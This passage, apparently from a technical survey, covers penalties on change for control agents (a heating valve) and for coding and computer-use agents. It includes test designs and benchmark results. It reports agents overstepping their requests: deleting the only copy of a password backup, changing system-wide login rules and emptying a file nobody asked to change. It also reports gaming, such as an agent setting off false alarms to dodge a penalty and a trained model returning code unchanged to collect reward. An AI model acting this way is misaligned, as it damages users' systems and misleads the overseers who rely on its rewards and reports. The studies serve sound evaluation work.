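which is 39% for the valve. With a quadratic loss, this agent closes 39% of the gap each minute. That is the same rate as the many-period rule's when the agent doesn't discount the future, so gradual adjustment has a worst-case guarantee as well as being optimal on average in the finance model. However the target moves, the total cost is at most 2.56 times the best achievable in hindsight.

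The guarantee weakens as the penalty on change grows, and at λ = 200 the ratio is 20.5. The guarantee also only compares the agent with the best path in hindsight, so an agent can satisfy it and still perform badly when even that path does badly.

### Losses that are not convex

*Revisiting Smoothed Online Learning* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) shows how much of the guarantee depends on the shape of the loss. It uses a weaker condition, quadratic growth, under which the loss at distance d from the best action exceeds the minimum by at least (m/2)d². The loss can still have local maxima and minima away from the best action.

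| Loss function | Best guarantee listed | At m = 0.25 | At m = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex | ½(1 + √(1 + 4/m)) | 2.56 | 10.5 |
| Convex, with quadratic growth | 1 + 2/√m | 5 | 21 |
| Quadratic growth only | 1 + 4/m | 17 | 401 |

The guarantee in the last row applies to an agent that ignores the cost of movement and jumps to the best action in every round. It is an open question whether an agent could achieve a better guarantee by taking that cost into account. For the valve whose pipes bang between 40 and 50, m is only 0.04, so the guaranteed ratio is 101, which is too large to be of much use.

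Forecasts can help even when losses are not convex. *Online Optimization with Predictions and Non-convex Losses* (Lin, Goel and Wierman, 2019) gives two conditions under which an agent that sees the next w losses perfectly can keep its total cost within a factor of 1 + O(1/w) of the lowest possible, so the excess shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/w. The loss must grow at least as fast as the movement cost as the agent gets further from the best action, and splitting a move into smaller ones must not reduce its cost by more than a fixed factor.

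Lin and colleagues' method makes several overlapping plans, each of which returns to the best action at regular intervals. For convex losses, the agent follows the average of the plans. For non-convex losses, it picks one plan at random, since the average of two good settings may be a bad one. They also prove that forecasts cannot always bring an agent close to the optimum. In their counterexample, the agent must stay inside a convex region that changes every round.

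### Forecasts that may be wrong

A method that uses unreliable forecasts has two competitive ratios, which *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2026) calls consistency (when the forecasts are perfect) and robustness (when they are arbitrarily bad). According to the survey, a method with the best possible combination of the two can still do badly when the forecasts are only slightly wrong.

With a quadratic movement cost, the two goals conflict sharply. *Smoothed Online Optimization with Unreliable Predictions* (Rutten, Christianson and colleagues, 2022) also considers a long calm before a shock. If the agent trusts the forecast and leaves 40 early, but the shock never comes, staying at 40 would have cost zero. The agent's ratio is then infinite, however small its move. An agent that guarantees a finite ratio even when forecasts are wrong must therefore stay at 40 until the shock comes, even if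 the forecast is perfect. If the most sharply curved losses have 40 times the curvature of the least curved, such an agent cannot guarantee a ratio below 2.33 with perfect forecasts, hardly better than the 2.56 it can guarantee without any.

With a proportional charge for movement, the conflict is less absolute. For a single action and convex losses, Rutten and colleagues give a method with a consistency of 1 + δ and a robustness of

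1 + 3/δ + 2/δ²

At δ = 0.1, the agent is within 10% of the optimum when forecasts are perfect but may incur 231 times the optimal cost when they are imperfect. Provably, no method with that consistency can have a robustness ratio below 5, so there may be room for improvement. Without forecasts, the best guarantee is twice the optimal cost. For non-convex losses, the robustness ratio has to grow exponentially with 1/δ. The method for that case switches between the forecast and a fallback rule, and has to keep a record of how both have performed. An agent without memory provably cannot benefit from unreliable forecasts.

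A different kind of guarantee avoids some of this pessimism. Zhang and colleagues combine any two rules so that the total cost exceeds that of one rule by at most a constant, and that of the other by an amount that grows like √(T log T) over T rounds. The losses must be convex and the range of actions bounded, as the valve's is. A designer could pair the simple gradual rule with one that follows a forecast. If the forecast is good, the average extra cost per minute compared with following it shrinks towards zero. If it is bad, the agent loses at most a fixed amount compared with the simple rule. This is consistent with the result about the long calm, because the guarantee allows a fixed loss even when the best path costs nothing.

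Sometimes the agent has to act before it sees the present target. *Smoothed Online Optimization for Target Tracking* (Zeynali, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a computing cluster that divides its machines between training AI models and answering users' requests. The operator allocates machines before knowing the demand, and pausing a training job of several hundred gigabytes is expensive. After each round, the basic method works out what an agent that had known the demand would have done, and starts its next decision from that position. A second version also uses forecasts, with a setting for how far to trust them. On data from Google Cloud, this version performed nearly as well as an agent that knew the present demand before acting.

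### When the agent must move to learn

All these agents could see how good every action would have been. In a bandit problem, the agent learns only the loss of the action it took, so it must change its action to find out whether another is better. As *The Price of Partial Information with Switching Costs* (2026) notes, a penalty on change therefore also penalises learning.

Researchers measure how much a switching penalty hurts performance by regret, which is the agent's total loss, including any switching penalties, minus that of the best single action. If the agent observes every action's loss, its regret over T rounds grows like √T, with or without a switching penalty. If it observes only the loss of the action it chose, regret still grows like √T without a penalty, but roughly like T^(2/3) with a fixed penalty per switch. When T grows 1,000-fold, √T grows about 32-fold and T^(2/3) grows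 100-fold.

The exponent comes from a simple method in which the agent keeps each action for a block of B rounds. It then switches at most T/B times, and its regret from choosing poor actions is about √(TB). The two amounts are equal when B is T^(1/3), and both are then T^(2/3). Gan (2026), in *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs*, proved in November 2026 that this method is not quite optimal. The best possible regret for K actions grows like

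K^(1/3) T^(2/3) / log^(2/3)(2 + T/K)

as long as this is below T. Gan's method switches at random times within each block and gives more weight to losses observed just before and after a switch, because they allow the most direct comparison of two actions.

This result requires a moving target. The higher regret arises when losses can follow any pattern. *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2025) shows that if each action's rewards instead come from a fixed distribution, switching costs do not affect the best achievable regret in the long run.

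A model that can evaluate untried actions also removes the problem. *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts* (2026) considers an agent that chooses among N controllers and can calculate the loss each would have incurred. The agent's regret grows like √(T log N). If it instead used fixed blocks and drew a controller afresh at the start of each, its regret would again grow like T^(2/3). A heating agent with a good simulator of the building could compare valve settings without moving the valve.

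Regret against the best single setting is a weak measure when the target moves, because that setting may itself perform poorly. Zhang and colleagues therefore also compare the agent with a sequence of actions that moves a total distance P. For convex losses whose full shape the agent sees after acting, regret against this sequence over T rounds grows no faster than √(T(1 + P)), up to a constant factor. If the sequence moves a little in every round, P grows in proportion to T and so does the bound, which then no longer guarantees that the average regret per round shrinks.

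### Emergencies

In an emergency, delay does more harm than abrupt change. Suppose a pipe bursts while the valve is at 50 and must close, and each point of opening does 100 units of damage a minute. Closing the valve at once incurs an action-change penalty of 2,500. The gradual rule with k = 0.371 reduces that penalty to about 570, but the water it lets through does about 8,470 units of damage. Closing at once is better whenever the damage exceeds about 23 units per point per minute. With a hard cap of 2 points a minute, the damage reaches 60,000 units before the valve is shut.

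An agent that knew about the damage would close the valve at once, or nearly so, because the loss would outweigh the penalty. An agent may respond too slowly if the designer has fixed its speed, if it never met a burst pipe in training, or if it is short-sighted. Zhang and colleagues prove that under a proportional charge, an agent that counts only the present round can have an unbounded competitive ratio if the charge per unit is higher than the rate at which the loss grows. With a charge of 20 per point and damage of 15 per point per minute, such an agent never closes the valve. After ten minutes the damage is 7,500, while the charge for closing the valve would have been 1,000.

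Adjusting λ online can make matters worse. Raising λ after every reported loss makes sense only if the agent caused the loss by doing too much. If the agent caused it by moving too slowly, a higher λ slows it down further.

A designer can instead make λ depend on the state, as Cao and colleagues did for their racing car, and set it near zero when a pressure alarm sounds. This works only if the agent can observe the alarm and has encountered it in training. The agent may also learn to set off false alarms. Moving the valve 10 points gradually has a total cost of about 37 in normal conditions, so the agent gains if it can set off a false alarm for less than that and then move the valve without penalty.

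Another remedy is to detect a break by comparing each reading with its forecast. Suppose forecast errors are normally distributed and independent from minute to minute. If the agent treats any error above three standard deviations as a break, it has about four false alarms a day. Raising the threshold to four reduces this to one every 11 days, but a real shift of three standard deviations then takes an average of 6.3 minutes to detect, instead of 2. The higher threshold is clearly better if a burst pipe changes the pressure by 20 standard deviations, but no threshold detects small shifts both quickly and reliably.

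The agent can also respond to losses without deciding whether a break has occurred. In Gan's bandit method, a large loss makes the agent more likely to take a detour, in which it tries a randomly drawn action for a limited time and then returns to its original choice. This lowers the expected loss if actions that do badly now tend to keep doing badly. It would not be enough for the burst pipe, because the random action might not close the valve, and even if it did, the valve would reopen when the detour ended.

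An override is a separate rule that closes the valve regardless of the agent's objective. It works even if the agent has never encountered an emergency, but a faulty sensor can trigger the kind of jump that the penalty was meant to prevent. In the example, a false alarm would add about 4,100 to the total cost: 2,500 for closing the valve, 625 for a minute off target and about 980 for reopening it gradually. A genuine alarm would reduce the total by about 6,540 compared with the gradual rule, so the override is worth having if at least 39% of its alarms are genuine. If closing the valve suddenly can crack an old joint, the required share is higher, and the designer might let the override close it over ten seconds instead. It is also safer if the override can only close the valve and a person has to approve reopening it, provided that a closed valve is safe, which it may not be on a freezing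 night.

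## Testing whether an agent's changes stay bounded

An agent that adjusts its valve smoothly on an ordinary day may still crack a joint, react to noise or undo the caretaker's work, because each of these faults appears only under particular conditions. A designer can create those conditions one at a time in a simulator. In every run, the program should record the largest single step, the total distance travelled, the lag behind the target, the number of reversals, any effects that outlast the run, and the task reward. Running a second agent, trained without the penalty, on the same random numbers helps show which behaviour the penalty caused.

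### Six tests for the valve

The first test is a sudden jump in the target, from 40 to 50 in one run and from 40 to 90 in another. Under the quadratic rule with k = 0.371, the largest step is 3.7 points in the first run and 18.6 in the second. A designer who tried only the small jump might wrongly conclude that the valve never moves faster than 4 points a minute.

The next test raises the target by 1 point a minute for half an hour and then lowers it at the same rate. The lag should settle at a constant value, 1.7 points for this rule, and the valve should reverse only once. No single step is large, but the valve is about 28 points from where it started when the target turns, so this test also shows whether a limit on total distance works.

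In the noise test, the true target stays at 50 and each reading has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 points. A valve that copies its readings travels about 135 points an hour, while one with k = 0.371 travels about 39. Reversals are less useful to the designer here because the two rates are closer, with the copying valve reversing on 67% of its moves and the slower one on 56%.

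In the fourth test, the target is 90, but a joint cracks at some setting between 60 and 80. The simulator picks a new cracking point for each run so that the agent can't memorise it. After the run, the tester returns the valve to 40 and checks whether the pressure also returns to its earlier level. In a chaotic simulator, the tester should compare averages over many states, as the SafeLife score does. The tester also needs many runs before the absence of cracks is good evidence that the agent avoids them. If each run has a 3% chance of cracking the joint, there is still about a 5% chance of seeing no cracks in 100 runs.

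The next test uses a task that the agent can split into steps. The agent has one minute, ten minutes or ten hours to make the same 10-point move, and it acts every six seconds in some runs and every minute in others. The total penalty should fall as the number of steps grows, because this reduction is what leads the agent to move gradually. It is a bad sign if the final position also changes, for example if the valve stops at 50 in the short runs but drifts to 100 in the long ones.

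In the last test, someone else changes the world during the run. A caretaker closes the valve for the weekend, or a technician turns it by hand from 50 to 40. The technician's change can expose a simple bug in which the program calculates the penalty from the agent's last command instead of the valve's actual position. The agent can then repeat the command "50" without any penalty, and the valve jumps 10 points back to 50.

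| Test | Warning sign | Likely fault | Design choice to revisit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden jump | The largest step covers the whole gap | Weak penalty, fixed charge per move, or an agent that can't observe its last action | Form and weight of the penalty, contents of the state |
| Sudden jump | The valve stops short or never moves | Proportional charge, or a short-sighted agent | Form of the penalty, discount factor |
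| Steady drift | The lag keeps growing | A cap slower than the target | Size of the cap |
| Steady drift | The valve keeps rising after it has passed the falling target | An outdated forecast | How fast the agent updates its forecast |
| Noise | The valve travels as far as without the penalty | The agent treats errors as movements of the target | Adjustment rate, and a separate estimate of the target |
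| Hidden threshold | Lasting damage after a step of ordinary size | The penalty ignores consequences | An impact measure or a hard limit |
| Small steps | Longer runs end further from the start | The penalty limits speed but not distance | What the agent pays for |
| Changed baseline | The agent reverses other people's changes | Starting-state baseline | Baseline |
| Changed baseline | The agent undoes its own work after collecting the reward | Baseline of inaction from the start | Baseline, or how the task pays its reward |
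| Any | Little change and little reward | Penalty too heavy | Weight of the penalty |

### Measuring change without a dial

Valve settings of 40 and 50 are 10 points apart, but there is no such distance between deleting a file and buying a plane ticket. A language-model agent's actions are edits, commands and purchases, so a tester needs another way to measure change. There are four obvious measures, and each can overstate or understate how much has changed.

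| Measure | High for a harmless change | Low for a harmful one |
|---|---|---|
| Lines edited | Renaming a variable throughout a program | One line that turns on password logins for every account |
| Files touched | Updating 20 files after moving a function they use | Deleting the only copy of a password file |
| Permissions used | Using an administrator account to read a log | Deleting the wrong file with a permission the task required |
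| Ease of undoing | Permanently deleting a temporary file nobody needs | Exposing a private server to the internet for an hour |

Edits have the best-developed measure, edit distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. An agent cannot lower its total by splitting a large edit into small ones, because the distances of the small edits add up to at least the distance between the first version and the last. Edit distance also reflects how much work an edit is to review. In *When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026), three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of working repairs, where both repairs in a pair fixed the same program. When the developers reached a decision, they found the repair with the smaller edit distance easier to review about 95% of the time.

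A change that is easy to review can still be unsafe. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an agent that had to create an account with limited access changed the login rules for the whole computer. Dividing the size of an edit by the length of the program causes a different problem. Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *QiMeng-PRepair* that changing 1 line out of 3 then counts the same as changing 10 out of 30, although the larger edit is probably more work to check.

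Neither the number of files an agent changes nor the permissions it uses reflects what those files contain. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, asked four coding agents to tidy a folder containing two pieces of rubbish, two project files and an old backup. The backup held the only copy of the passwords for a live system, and three of the four agents deleted it. Deleting the backup affected one file and required the same permission as deleting the rubbish.

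How easily a change can be undone comes closest to measuring lasting harm, but it ignores what happens before anyone undoes the change. An unwanted purchase may be refundable, but only if the user notices it in time. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) therefore check the whole run for unrequested actions, such as adding a warranty to an order. They do this separately from checking whether the agent completed the task, because a list of criteria written in advance cannot cover every unrequested action an agent might take.

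Qu and colleagues count an action as overreach, whatever its size, if the request did not authorise it and it either changes something or reads sensitive data. The tester must decide what each request authorises without telling the agent, because a test that states the limits mostly measures whether the agent can follow stated limits. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, never overreached when the prompt spelled out the permitted scope, but it overreached in 17.1% of runs when only that passage was removed.

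### What recent tests find

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, October 2026) is a benchmark of about 7,400 tasks from 115 real software projects. Agents must write a missing function, delete a file, move a function to another file, or run or test existing code. Eleven checks look for unwanted changes and other failures, mostly by comparing the files with their expected contents.

On the code-writing tasks, agents made unintended changes to the surrounding code in up to 21.5% of cases. The check on function bodies found unintended changes in up to 59.33% of cases, but only to the written description at the top of the function. The check covers only this description on these tasks because the new code is supposed to differ from the reference. On file tasks, where the check covers the whole function, the highest rate was 38%.

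Each maximum also comes from one combination of a model and an agent framework, the software that gives the model its tools. The 59.33% was for GPT-5 in OpenHands and the 21.5% for a Qwen model in smolagents. The corresponding rates for Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, were 2.17% and 0.17% on the same tasks. However, Claude Code created unrequested files in 79% of the runs in which it only had to run or test code. All of these models date from 2025.

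Qu and colleagues also found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 overreached in 1.1% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the framework. OpenHands, which stops to ask before it continues, had the lowest rates. In *SNARE* (2026), 19.51% of 10,000 runs on harmless requests involved overreach, but that method deliberately allocates more runs to the situations that trigger overreach most often.

In their computer-use study from February 2026, Jones and colleagues went further and searched for requests that lead to harm. They started with 66 ordinary tasks, such as managing files or changing settings. A language model rewrote each request slightly, either leaving out a detail or giving the agent more freedom, which produced 361 starting versions. If the agent completed a version without harm, the model revised the wording and tried again, up to ten times. Other models checked that the request still sounded harmless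 and realistic.

| Agent | Versions that led to harm: operating-system tasks | Versions that led to harm: tasks across several programs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 72.5% | 60.8% |
| Operator | 81.6% | 67.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus (sample of 120) | 85.0% | 86.7% |

These figures measure how easily a search can find a harmful case, not how often one occurs in normal use. For Haiku and Operator, the table includes only tasks that caused no harm in five runs with the original wording. The automatic judge made some mistakes, and human reviewers confirmed 79.5% of the harmful cases they checked. For Haiku, about one version in ten led to harm that the judge rated high or critical. Jones and colleagues also gave 117 of the confirmed requests to seven other agents, and between 35% and 54% caused harm at least once in three attempts.

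*VERIHARM-BENCH* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, November 2026) is a benchmark of 150 shell-scripting tasks that needs no judge. Each task has one program that tests whether the agent did the task and another that tests for a particular kind of harm. In one task, the agent has to append a second file to a first and renumber the lines. A small addition to the request requires that running the script again not append the same content twice. One agent met this requirement by emptying the second file, which nobody had asked it to change.

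Four agents completed 95.1% of the tasks on average, but only 37.0% without causing the harm. In another 58.2%, they did what the user asked but also caused damage. Claude Opus 4.8 completed the most tasks, 98.7%, and would have ranked first on task reward alone, but it had the lowest rate of safe success, 26.7%. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest, 44.7%.

As in the computer-use study, the selection of tasks raises the rate, because every task in the benchmark had already led a weaker agent to cause the harm it tests for. Human reviewers considered 84% of a sample of 25 valid. On the other hand, each test checks for only one kind of harm, and only in the final state of the system. If an agent gives everyone access to a private file and later restores the restriction, the test does not detect it.

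Do and colleagues also tried to reduce unwanted changes. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, written rules in the prompt left the average failure rate at about 13% in smolagents and lowered it from 18.2% to 17.0% in OpenHands. They then gave the agents the relevant rules and a few specialised tools chosen for each task, such as one that can edit only the body of a single function. The failure rate fell to 6.1% in smolagents and 12.3% in OpenHands, and the agents followed their instructions more often. However, the OpenHands agents could still use the general file editor and the command line, so the specialised tools did not strictly limit what they could change.

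### Prompting and training for smaller edits

Several experiments have tested whether coding models can learn to change less. Zhu and colleagues put one or two small bugs into each of 400 working Python functions, so they knew the smallest repair. Models often changed far more code than necessary. GPT-5.4 fixed a one-line mistake by deleting five lines and adding 60, and its version passed the same five tests as the one-line repair.

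Zhu and colleagues found that telling models to "keep as much of the original code as possible" reduced the excess edit, the share of code changed beyond the smallest repair. Across 50 combinations of models and settings, the excess edit fell from 0.195 to 0.131 on average, and the success rate rose by 2.3 percentage points. But Ke and colleagues found that a similar instruction lowered GPT-4's success rate on Verilog, a language for designing chips, from 69.5% to 56.0%.

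Zhu and colleagues then trained a model with 4 billion parameters by reinforcement learning. A failed repair earned −0.2, and one that passed the tests earned

0.1 − 1.0 × excess edit

This is a penalty on change in the formal sense, with the smallest repair as the baseline and λ = 1. The penalty is heavy, because a working repair with an excess edit above 0.3 scores worse than a failure. Even so, the model repaired 78.2% of programs with kinds of bugs that were not in the training data, compared with 73.5% for a model rewarded only for passing the tests. Its excess edit was also smaller, at 0.050 compared with 0.189. But every bug in this experiment had a tiny repair, so the penalty favoured correct repairs. Tasks that need large rewrites would test the penalty harder.

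On real Java bugs, the penalty had almost no effect on the success rate, which was 7.4% before training and 7.0% after. The average edit shrank from 52 tokens to 35.

The penalty used by Ke and colleagues doesn't require a known smallest repair. The model attempts the same repair several times, and each correct attempt earns

1 − β × P

where P is between 0 and 1 and is higher for edits that are large compared with the other correct attempts. The penalty applies only when enough of the attempts are correct, at least 80% in the best version. With β = 0.05, every correct repair earns at least 0.95 and every incorrect one earns 0, so the model never gains by giving up a correct repair for a smaller edit. The table compares this reward with one for correctness alone. A small repair here is one that changes no more than the reference solution does.

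| Model size and language | Correct, without penalty | Correct, with penalty | Correct and small, without penalty | Correct and small, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, Python | 89.8% | 91.2% | 47.4% | 81.6% |
| 7 billion parameters, Verilog | 68.4% | 68.7% | 8.5% | 68.1% |
| 3 billion parameters, Python | 80.5% | 79.1% | 34.3% | 68.0% |
| 3 billion parameters, Verilog | 47.9% | 52.6% | 18.6% | 37.4% |

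Training for correctness alone made the edits larger. It also greatly reduced the share of the larger model's Verilog repairs that were both correct and small, which was 36.7% before any training. A heavier penalty (β = 0.25) lowered the larger model's success rate on Python to 88.8% and also reduced the share of correct and small repairs.

Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *CROCODIL*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters to edit functions that other models had written in the programming language Rust. Their reward multiplies a score for passing the tests by

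1 / (1 + 0.33 × D_m/D_h)

where D_m is the size of the model's edit and D_h is the size of the human developer's. Training roughly halved the size of the edits. The share of edits that passed every test rose on code by each of the four other models, from 12.4% to 20.9% in the best case, but fell from 24.1% to 20.3% on code the model had written itself. Prompting alone did not reliably reduce the size of this model's edits.

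The trained model also returned the function unchanged in about 20% of cases, which the formula helps explain. An unchanged function that still compiles and passes its old tests scores about 0.6, even though the model hasn't done the task. A perfect edit scores 0.75 if it is the same size as the developer's, but less than 0.6 if it is more than about twice that size. Zhong and colleagues observed that the model sometimes skipped small changes it should have made, such as using a new name wherever the old one appeared. A test that measured only edit size would count these omissions as an improvement.

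All three training experiments penalise change in the formal sense, but only for a single edit to one function, not for the changes an agent accumulates over many commands, files and purchases. *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon* (2026) trains agents on software tasks with many steps and penalises long responses and tool errors. However, its main reward is 1 if the final code passes all the tests and 0 otherwise, regardless of what else the agent changed.
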